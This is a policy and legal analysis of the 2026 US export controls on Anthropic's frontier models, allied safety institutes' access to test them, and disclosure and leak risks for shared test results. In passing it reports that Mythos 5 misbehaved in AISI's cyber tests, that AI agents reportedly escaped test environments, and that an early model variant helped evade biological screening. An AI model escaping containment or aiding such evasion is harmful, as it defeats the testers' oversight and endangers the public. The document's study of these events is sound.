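Lutnick's first letter cited two legal grounds, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

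Both grounds assume that there is an export to control. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 support the view that remote use isn't an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, also supports this view. The bill, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, and it would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

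Commerce could reply that a user can effectively copy a model by querying it enough. In distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak because the rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though programmers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Even if distillation counted as an export, it would be a reason to restrict someone collecting answers on a vast scale, which an institute running a few weeks of tests would not normally need to do.

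A better argument for Commerce is based on the models' answers. Rozenshtein points out that instructions for a cyberattack might be "information necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, and a user who reads them has clearly received that information. But the letter did not identify the controlled items that the models might help someone build, and it covered all foreign use, including harmless questions. Rozenshtein thinks a complete ban would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block dangerous answers, the point the two sides disputed.

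Another difficulty is the letter's breadth. Section 744.22 is about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter also covered people with no apparent connection to it, such as a Canadian accountant. Commerce could argue that diversion often runs through friendly countries, and that a company can't rule it out if it can't identify its users. That argument is particularly weak for AISI, because Anthropic could identify its staff by name. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about military intelligence had some factual basis but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

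Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption for published software, since the public could already use Fable. But this is hard to reconcile with the company's best argument, which is that letting people query a model does not release it. If that is right, letting the public query a model does not publish it either.

Four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure, asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires for emerging technologies (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

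Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on that question. On the published arguments, the critics have the stronger case about remote access, largely because BIS's own statements support them. But Anthropic shut down access within hours and negotiated afterwards, as most companies probably would. If a government can expect that response, it can cut off foreign users for a few weeks even when its legal argument is open to challenge.

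Commerce has also not explained what would make it act again. Hoefer distinguishes between restricting only models that add to what adversaries can already do and restricting any model with a sensitive ability, and notes that no published standard links CAISI's findings to restrictions. This gives a foreign institute a reason to withhold warnings. If AISI told Washington that an American model was unusually good at hacking, Commerce might respond with an order that ended AISI's access.

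### What happened to foreign institutes

AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's statement. The 12 June order then covered every foreign person, a term that includes foreign governments. The published extracts from the letter contain no exemption for allies or safety testing, and Britain reportedly asked for one and was refused. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to let AISI keep using either model, at least on Commerce's reading of the law.

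It is unclear from public records whether AISI lost its connection on 12 June. Anthropic announced that it was removing access "for all users", which probably included institutes, but testers sometimes use separate connections from customers. Either way, AISI would have kept the records of its earlier tests. The published extracts don't mention those records, and AISI could continue studying them in London.

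The exemption of 26 June probably did not help foreign institutes. Anthropic described the approved recipients as "U.S. organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure". The exemption covered foreign nationals only if they worked for Anthropic or an approved organisation, so a British engineer at an American electricity company might have had access to Mythos 5 while AISI did not.

Foreign access returned in stages after Commerce lifted the licence requirement. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was cleared for American organisations and that the company would "coordinate with the government" about international partners, according to MLex (2026). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) shows that AISI had access by July, when Mythos 5 misbehaved in its cyber tests. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access only in September, after months of talks, according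 to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Export law no longer blocked ENISA's access during those months. The delay may have had several causes, but Anthropic had told Commerce it would work with the government on releases, and such a promise can limit foreign access even without a licence requirement.

### Licences and exceptions for allied governments

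If Commerce controlled a model again, a developer could apply for an individual licence to give AISI access. The application could name the institute, the model version and the purpose, and BIS could attach conditions, such as a ban on passing the model to anyone else. This would suit an institute well, except that BIS reviews commonly take weeks and AISI may have only a few weeks with a model before its release. Applying before testing began, with one application covering a series of models, would help.

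Commerce can also exempt recipients by letter, as it did on 26 June. This is quick when the department is willing, but an institute has no right to an exemption and no published criteria to meet.

The EAR also contain licence exceptions, which let exporters send certain controlled items without applying for a licence. Two look suitable for institutes at first sight.

Licence Exception GOV lets exporters send many controlled items to agencies of "cooperating" national governments, including Britain's, for official use in their own territory. AISI should qualify because it belongs to a government department. The exception also covers exports on the US government's behalf, including for some cooperative programmes with other governments, so it might cover a joint test that CAISI had arranged.

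Licence Exception STA (Strategic Trade Authorization) depends more on the destination country than on who receives the item. It allows a range of controlled items to go to 37 close partners, and a smaller range to a few other countries. The recipient must first sign a statement accepting conditions that include limits on re-export. An institute could easily sign this, but would then need to check American rules before sharing the item with other members of the Network.

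| Institute | GOV, as a cooperating government | STA |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Probably | Yes, for eligible items |
| Institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea | Probably, if part of the government | Yes, for eligible items |
| Singapore's institute | Doubtful, since it is at a university | For a smaller range of items |
| EU AI Office | Doubtful, since the EU is not a national government | Probably, as an export to Belgium |
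| Kenya's institute | No | No |

Neither exception would have helped AISI in June. STA applies to controls that come from an item's entry on the list, but Lutnick's order came from a letter about diversion. The section he cited allows only the parts of GOV that serve the US government's staff and agencies. The letter also explicitly called for an individual licence.

The exceptions would be more useful if BIS put advanced models back on the control list, but that would depend on the entry it chose. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category for emerging technologies it has not yet classified properly. Items there normally need a licence for every country except Canada, and the only standing exception is for the US government. Unless BIS added a broader exception, AISI would need a licence to receive a model, while Canada's institute would not. A list entry that exempted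 allied testing bodies would avoid this and give developers firmer assurance than a private letter.

### British and Chinese controls

British export law applies to what AISI sends out of the United Kingdom, in addition to any American re-export rules. It covers software and technology sent electronically, and its control lists include much the same cyber and biological technology as the American list. The British lists do not appear to have a general entry for AI models or weights. Britain has no broad equivalent of the deemed export rule, so showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in London does not normally need a British licence, although stricter rules apply to assistance with weapons of mass destruction.

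AISI could therefore send most of its findings to an ally without a British licence. Open general licences cover many exports of controlled items to a few close partners, but sending a controlled record to Kenya would more often need individual approval. Ministers could also add model weights to the control list. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, might then need a licence to send a model from there to an institute abroad.

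China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

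If China adopts the draft as written, a foreign institute could query a restricted Chinese model over the internet without an export licence, but the developer might need one to install the model on the institute's own servers. BIS made a similar distinction before June 2026. The developer would still have to agree to the test, and the institute might not want to send its secret questions to a server in China.

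## Can the United States decide which allies test American models?

The US government can delay or prevent an ally's test of an American model without using export law, by asking the developer to withhold the model. US officials reportedly made such a request in September 2026, after Anthropic had released one major model without a British test. They reportedly dropped the request in October. A developer may legally ignore such a request, but the June export order had shown how quickly officials could take stronger measures.

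### The executive order of 2 June

Under the White House order on voluntary testing, the US government may have a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it. Their early access is meant to promote innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which suggests that these partners are more likely to be banks or power companies than foreign testing bodies.

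The order doesn't forbid a developer from giving AISI the model during those 30 days. AISI would have to wait only if letting it test a model counted as releasing the model to a trusted partner, and the order doesn't specify whether it does. Companies worried that the 90-day period in an earlier draft could stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests, according to The Washington Times (2026).

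The order rules out mandatory licensing through its testing framework but preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days later, Commerce used its export powers against Anthropic. The order also doesn't stop officials from making informal requests. Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI publicly agreed to limit the release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the company's executives said the order's voluntary framework did not exist yet.

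In July, two unnamed sources told CNBC that the government would now have to approve the companies' lists of early partners. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The official added that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", in a statement quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can make the final decision and still choose what it thinks the government wants.

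This kind of influence works only on closed models, whose developers control who can use them. The US government's review process covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Once a developer has published a model's weights, AISI can download them without asking anyone.

### Britain's request and the G7 talks

After the 12 June export order cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the British government spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An unnamed official called an exemption for any country "completely illogical" in the New York Post's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). Narayan, Britain's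 AI minister, spoke publicly about what the ban meant for defence.

The Post described a request covering British nationals and companies in general. It is unclear whether Britain also asked for something narrower and easier to police, such as access for AISI's staff alone.

An unnamed official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the ban would last until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps a few weeks. That reason would come up again in September. Officials also indicated that they were more likely to lift the ban for everyone than for Britain alone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. They lifted it for everyone on 30 June, so Britain regained access without establishing that an ally deserved special treatment.

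Other allies tried a different approach at the summit of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, in Evian, France. Over dinner on 15 June, some of their representatives and Lutnick discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, according to three unnamed diplomats quoted by Rose, Rinke and Payne in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*. A White House official mentioned only "an open line of communication with our allies". President Emmanuel Macron of France led further talks two days later, with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI present, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

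The partners could have been countries or companies. The difference matters for testing because a scheme for companies might have given Mythos 5 to a British bank but not to AISI. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that the dinner produced no agreement. The plan became less urgent when Commerce lifted the ban, and no scheme between governments seems to have followed. The "trusted partners" in Trump's executive order are a separate arrangement.

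### The EU's wait for Mythos

Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the export order took it away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The day after the Commerce Department lifted the controls, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic. In the meantime, the EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

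The talks took another ten weeks. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then Anthropic had released the next version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

Ordinary negotiations over security and contract terms may explain part of the delay. Regnier said ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, so a general American policy of keeping models from the EU is unlikely. The EU's legal powers over developers played no visible part, and ENISA does not hold those powers.

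### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received the model. Unnamed British officials told the paper they feared a wider turn to protectionism.

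There is good evidence that Anthropic withheld the model. Its announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The reason is less certain. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to international partners, but didn't explain why AISI had to wait.

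A possible explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners got the models. The official said the government had made the request "because they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

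Neither official was named, but they worked for governments with different interests and spoke to different news organisations, so the request was probably real. It is less likely that officials had applied the policy to every model, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, as a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out on the record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it. The Americans may have finished with GPT-6 Astra by then, or they may have applied the policy less strictly to OpenAI.

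On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. According to The Straits Times, Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters by the next day. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) calls the change a big win for Britain but relies on The Telegraph's reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation. If the same request explains the missing test of Mythos 5.1, that request was in effect for almost six weeks or longer.

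### Has AISI's access resumed?

AISI had access to at least one important new model after the reported reversal. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't arrange. The target was a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to reassess their defences.

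OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before AISI published its paper, and the abstract doesn't state when AISI got the model. The paper therefore shows that OpenAI was cooperating closely with AISI, but not that AISI tested the model before its release.

The evidence about Anthropic is weaker. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work could apply to use it, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This was more open than the American-only launch of Mythos 5.1. But applying to use a model after its launch is different from testing it beforehand, so the new arrangement doesn't show whether AISI has regained early access to Anthropic's models.

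### Should American testers go first?

The American case is strongest for models that are good at hacking. Officials might reasonably want to fix the weaknesses that Mythos reportedly found in secure government systems before more people can use such a model. They might also worry that a foreign tester could fail to contain the model, and the July incident in AISI's cyber tests gives that worry some support.

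American defenders need time with a model to repair their systems before attackers get it. They can have that time while AISI tests the model, provided AISI keeps it secure. Keeping the model from AISI does not repair any American system, and the date of the wider release matters much more to defenders than the date AISI starts testing.

The argument that the companies are American doesn't depend on any particular danger, so it could justify a permanent refusal as easily as a week's delay. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that US officials increasingly see America's lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes that relies on early access could look to them like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride expects more cases like Mythos 5.1 and calls any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two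 years "unserious".

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that restricting allies and their institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a cross-border crisis, such as an AI-enabled financial crash, and weakens the evidence and cooperation that governments would need. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If that is right, excluding AISI also hurts the United States, which may miss problems in American models that its own testers lack the staff to find.

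Allies also worry that the United States could trade access for concessions. Axios describes the restrictions as part of a broader transactional approach to alliances. After the Mythos 5.1 report, the American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it regulated online speech less. Byrne wasn't speaking for the government, but an informal request to a developer would let officials make such a trade without publishing a reason. Commerce had to cite legal grounds for its June order, which a customer could challenge in court. A foreign institute would have little to challenge if the developer chose to comply with an informal request.

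### A short delay or a refusal?

A delay of a few days may do little harm, especially if American testers start early enough, but testing periods are short. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, 22 days before release. It delivered its first findings after four days and its final report after 18, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

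Suppose OpenAI had offered AISI the same 22 days, but American testers had to go first. The table applies AISI's published testing plan to the time AISI would have left.

| American head start | Time left for AISI | What AISI could probably finish before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 days | Automated tests with a full write-up, and at least a week of attacks devised by hand |
| One week | 15 days | Automated tests with a full write-up, and perhaps a few attacks by hand |
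| Two weeks | 8 days | Automated tests with a hurried write-up |
| 22 days or more | None | Nothing |

Even the shortest of these delays would leave less time for the manual work and for the developer to respond. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outside filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused them all. With a two-week delay, SecureBio's first findings would have reached OpenAI only four days before release.

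The developer could avoid this by postponing the launch or by giving the Americans the model sooner. In either case, the American head start would only delay AISI. It would also help if officials set a time limit, because "until our systems are secure" could last indefinitely.

A long enough delay has much the same effect as a refusal. ENISA waited about ten weeks for Mythos 5 after Commerce lifted its controls, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. An institute that always waited that long would usually be testing the previous model. It could still find flaws in European software but could seldom give advance warning.

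After an outright refusal, AISI can still test the version on sale if the public can use the model. A refusal limits its testing most with a model like Mythos, which the developer gives only to chosen organisations. If AISI is not among them, Britain has to rely on what the developer and the US government decide to tell it.

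## Can shared results be forced into the open or leak?

A government that sends a confidential test result abroad exposes it to another country's disclosure law and to more people who might leak it. Almost anyone can request documents under the British and American laws, so a journalist whose request is refused in Britain can try again in the United States. The exemptions in British, American and EU law would probably protect most of a confidential report on an unreleased model, although no court appears to have ruled on such a request. A leak is harder to rule out, and its probability depends largely on how many organizations hold the report and how long it has to stay secret.

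Suppose AISI has tested an unreleased American model and, with the developer's agreement, sends a report to CAISI and the EU AI Office. The report describes the developer's safeguards, gives AISI's scores, explains a new way to bypass the safeguards and quotes a finding that CAISI supplied earlier. AISI has marked the report confidential, but no government has classified it. A journalist living in Paris asks all three bodies for a copy.

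### The request to AISI

AISI used to belong to the science ministry but is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to AISI's *AI Security Institute* page. The Cabinet Office would therefore handle the request under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, normally within 20 working days. Officials could redact the exempt parts but would have to release the rest. They would probably consider these exemptions:

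| Section | What it protects | Does the Act require a public-interest test? |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Information that someone else supplied in confidence | No, but the law of confidence has its own |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes |
| 24 | National security | Yes |
| 23 | Information from or about the intelligence agencies | No |
| 27 | Relations with other states, and confidential information from them | Yes |

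Section 41 suits the description of the safeguards because the developer supplied it in confidence and could sue if AISI published it. The claim would fail if the public interest in disclosure were strong enough, so officials still have to consider that interest, starting from the assumption that they should keep the description confidential.

Section 41 is unlikely to cover AISI's own scores, since nobody else supplied them. Officials would have to rely on section 43 and show that disclosure would be likely to harm the developer's business, which is easier before the model's release than afterwards. Section 41 is also unlikely to cover AISI's agreement with the developer. In 2006 a tribunal decided that Derry City Council could not treat its contract with the airline Ryanair as information the airline had provided, because the two had negotiated it together.

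Officials could withhold the new attack under section 24 and CAISI's finding under section 27. They would have to weigh the public interest in both cases, but a tribunal seems very unlikely to order them to publish a working attack. Section 23 would apply only if the report contained something from an agency on the Act's list, such as GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence service. AISI isn't on that list.

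British decisions on other requests mostly favour secrecy. The closest parallel is a request for the Home Office's evaluation of AI tools it had piloted on asylum applications. In ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Information Commissioner, who rules on complaints about refusals, let the ministry withhold the evaluation because it was confidential and part of policymaking. The Commissioner had also accepted commercial grounds for withholding details of ministers' meetings with Amazon, in ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025). A complaint can still lead to partial disclosure. In an election-related case, ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), the Commissioner upheld the use of section 24, but the ministry had released some of the information during the investigation.

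A tribunal ruled against the tax authority, HMRC, which would not confirm whether it held information about its use of generative AI. According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*, the tribunal gave "considerable force" to arguments about accountability and found that the harm HMRC feared was speculative. It ordered HMRC to confirm whether it held the information, and then either release it or justify a refusal. AISI might face a similar order if it refused even to confirm that it had tested a model already on sale.

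Requests about the government's dealings with AI developers have produced little. The government refused to release copies of its agreements with Anthropic and a dozen or so other organisations because answering the request would have exceeded the Act's cost limit. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that, in answer to a narrower question, the technology ministry admitted it had run no trials under its general partnership with OpenAI. That partnership is probably separate from AISI's testing terms.

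Members of Parliament can ask too, but ministers have no duty to give a full reply. In January 2026, one MP asked whether AISI had received early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan, the AI minister, answered that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The request to CAISI

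The American law, also called the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), has nine exemptions. Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 are the most relevant here, and officials who apply them don't have to weigh the public interest. But since 2016, officials have normally been able to withhold information only if another law forbids disclosure or they foresee that disclosure would cause some harm.

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information that is confidential and that the government obtained from a "person". The current meaning of "confidential" comes from *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop earned from food stamps. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that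 information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

The Court didn't decide whether information would still be confidential if the government hadn't promised to keep it private. CAISI could avoid the question by promising confidentiality in writing before AISI sends the report. AISI should count as a "person", because FOIA's definition excludes only US federal agencies and courts have applied it to foreign government bodies. AISI's scores are probably "commercial" because they describe a product that the developer intends to sell, but this is less certain because AISI itself sells nothing.

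CAISI's own scores are more exposed to disclosure than AISI's, because CAISI produced them itself and did not obtain them from anyone. It could still redact whatever would reveal the developer's secrets. In 2023 an appeals court let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold Boeing's documents about changes to the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, along with the agency's own comments that would have revealed their contents. The public had a very strong interest in those safety records, but the judges could not take it into account under Exemption 4.

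Under the Trade Secrets Act, it is a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's secrets without legal authority, and an employee who does so can lose the job and go to prison for up to a year. Courts generally read the Act as covering at least everything in Exemption 4, so CAISI could not decide on its own to publish the developer's information in the public interest. A CAISI official would also need legal authority to send a developer's secrets to London, which is a good reason to get the developer's consent in writing.

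Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires or permits secrecy. One such statute protects secrets shared under cooperative research agreements, but CAISI may not be able to use it because its testing agreements with developers are probably memoranda. Judges don't always agree on which statutes count, and the Department of Justice marks the disputed ones with asterisks in its list. Another statute lets the Defense and Energy Departments withhold some sensitive information that comes from foreign governments, but it doesn't cover the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. AISI's report might therefore be safer at the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, than at CAISI.

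The attack technique is the hardest part to protect. It may be dangerous without being a trade secret, and AISI invented it. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use Exemption 2, which concerns personnel rules, to withhold maps showing how far explosions at a weapons depot would likely reach. The Court noted that the government could classify such information instead.

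Classifying AISI's report would protect it under Exemption 1, which covers national security secrets, but CAISI staff without clearances could not read it. Officials may classify a document even after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part and the government has not already released it.

### A lawsuit over the American testing framework

The main American lawsuit in this area concerns the rules for testing rather than the results. On 7 August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text of the White House's voluntary testing framework, the names of the participating companies and the framework's legal authority. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also covered a government clearinghouse for software flaws.

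Neither the Treasury nor BIS had acknowledged the request by 1 September (El-Mallawany, 2026, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*). The White House science office said it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked for the text in the body of an email. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

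The science office soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost all of them were redacted, apart from the names of two officials. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total.

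The index of withheld records is more informative than the records released so far. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July, withheld partly under Exemptions 1 and 3. Officials reportedly told journalists in August that the framework was not classified. They may have classified it later, or the reports may have been wrong.

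Another 28 records are emails and a letter telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. These clearances are hard to reconcile with the White House's statement in July that it does not give approvals. The government withheld the records under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, partly because it had derived the names from developers' confidential customer lists. The public cannot tell whether a foreign institute was among the partners.

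For Exemption 3, the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects some of the cyber threat information that companies share. Officials might use the same law to withhold a developer's cyber test results, but it would be a poor fit for biology tests. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

### The request to the EU AI Office

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents that the European Commission holds, including those it received from others. The Paris journalist can therefore request AISI's report from the AI Office even though a British body wrote it. The AI Act's secrecy rule, Article 78, would strengthen the case for refusing the request.

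The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security or international relations, regardless of the public interest in release. The public security ground suits the attack technique, and the international relations ground could cover most of the report if Britain objected to its release. The Commission must also refuse access if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

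Before deciding whether to release a document, the Commission has to consult its author, unless the answer is already clear. AISI would probably ask the developer and CAISI for their views and pass on their objections, but it could not veto the release. EU member states have a stronger position because they can ask the Commission not to release their documents without their agreement, although they must then give reasons based on the regulation's exceptions. France's institute could make that request, but AISI can't because Britain has left the EU. The Commission needs the originator's consent to release documents classified Confidential or higher.

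Developers could not count on the EU courts to treat every test report as a trade secret. In 2020 the EU's highest court upheld decisions by the European Medicines Agency to release companies' reports of clinical and toxicology studies on approved drugs, because the companies had not shown specifically how disclosure would hurt them. An AI developer could argue that its case was different because its model was unreleased, but that argument would weaken after launch.

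### What should the public be able to learn?

El-Mallawany, a lawyer for Protect Democracy, argues that people need the framework's text to judge whether the government really tests models and has legal authority for what it does. In September, groups from the left and right made a similar demand in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked President Trump to publish the framework. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) quotes their warning that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust.

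The institutes keep different kinds of material secret for different reasons. AISI says it cannot publish all its results because they "often contain sensitive material". According to techUK (2024), a British trade association, AISI also keeps its detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation, presumably by developers who might train a model to pass. Developers mainly want to keep their technical secrets and their models' unannounced abilities from rivals.

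Both sides could therefore get most of what they want. The public could learn which version of a model an institute tested, whether its safeguards were on, what kinds of danger the testers looked for and whether the developer fixed the problems. It could also learn the terms on which governments receive and share results. None of this requires publishing an attack or a private test question. Developers already publish some of this information. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, described AISI's tests of the model, which makes it harder for officials to argue that the existence of such tests must stay secret after a launch.

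The argument for withholding results is stronger before a launch, and disclosure laws rarely work fast enough to matter then. The American agencies took 12 weeks to refuse Protect Democracy's request, about four times the 22 days SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) measured the value of the records "in weeks". By the time a requester gets an answer, customers can usually already use the model.

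Partner governments also have an interest in keeping shared results confidential, because Britain might send less to the US or the EU if it expected either to publish. The legal risk is small enough that it shouldn't normally stop an exchange. AISI can reduce it further by putting the developer's secrets and the attack technique in separate annexes, so that a recipient can release the main report without them.

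### What a leak could reveal

A leaker ignores the exemptions and probably won't redact anything. Criminals could immediately use the report's attack technique if it also worked on models already on sale. A hostile state could learn from even a summary result which developer's weights are most worth stealing, or competitors could learn which research to pursue. Tests can also cause security incidents without any leak. eWEEK reported that AI agents got out of their test environments.

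Investors might also pay for a result, because news about AI models can move share prices sharply. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on one day in January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that it could build a strong model cheaply. That news was public, but someone who had known it a week earlier could have made a lot of money.

Most test results would not affect a share price. American insider-trading law applies only to information that a reasonable investor would consider important, and British and EU rules only to information that is precise and likely to have a significant effect on the price. A routine score on a biology test would probably fail both standards. A finding that would force Google to postpone its next main model could meet them, and so could the discovery of a serious flaw in a listed company's software.

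Even if a developer is not listed, a result about its model might move the shares of its investors, suppliers or competitors. American law also covers trading in unlisted shares, whereas the British and EU rules mainly cover securities that trade on a market. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. The filing made the issue more pressing, because a leak while a company is selling its first shares could change their price or delay the sale.

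AISI can lawfully send a market-sensitive result to CAISI as part of its official duties, but a recipient who traded on it would probably break the law. A US statute explicitly bars federal employees from profiting from confidential information they learn at work. It places no such duty on foreign officials, so prosecutors would have to rely on more general rules. Even domestic cases can be difficult to prosecute. After an American health official allegedly leaked planned payment changes that a hedge fund then traded on, an appeals court in 2022 threw out most of the convictions because the information was not the government's "property". Institutes could depend less on prosecutors by barring everyone who sees an unreleased model's results from trading in the affected companies.

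### Ten recipients

Suppose AISI sends its report to ten bodies, and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance that all ten keep it secret that year is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. Over five years, the chance of a leak rises to about 64%. The 2% is an assumption, since there is no public record of leaks from institutes to base it on.

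It is also doubtful that the recipients' risks are independent. If all ten store the report on the same platform, one break-in could expose every copy. If half of each recipient's 2% risk comes from that platform and half from its own staff, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 10%, because the platform's failure is one event instead of ten. If a leak at one body always meant a leak at all of them, the chance would be 2%. As long as each recipient's risk stayed at 2%, the chance could not exceed 20%, however the risks were related.

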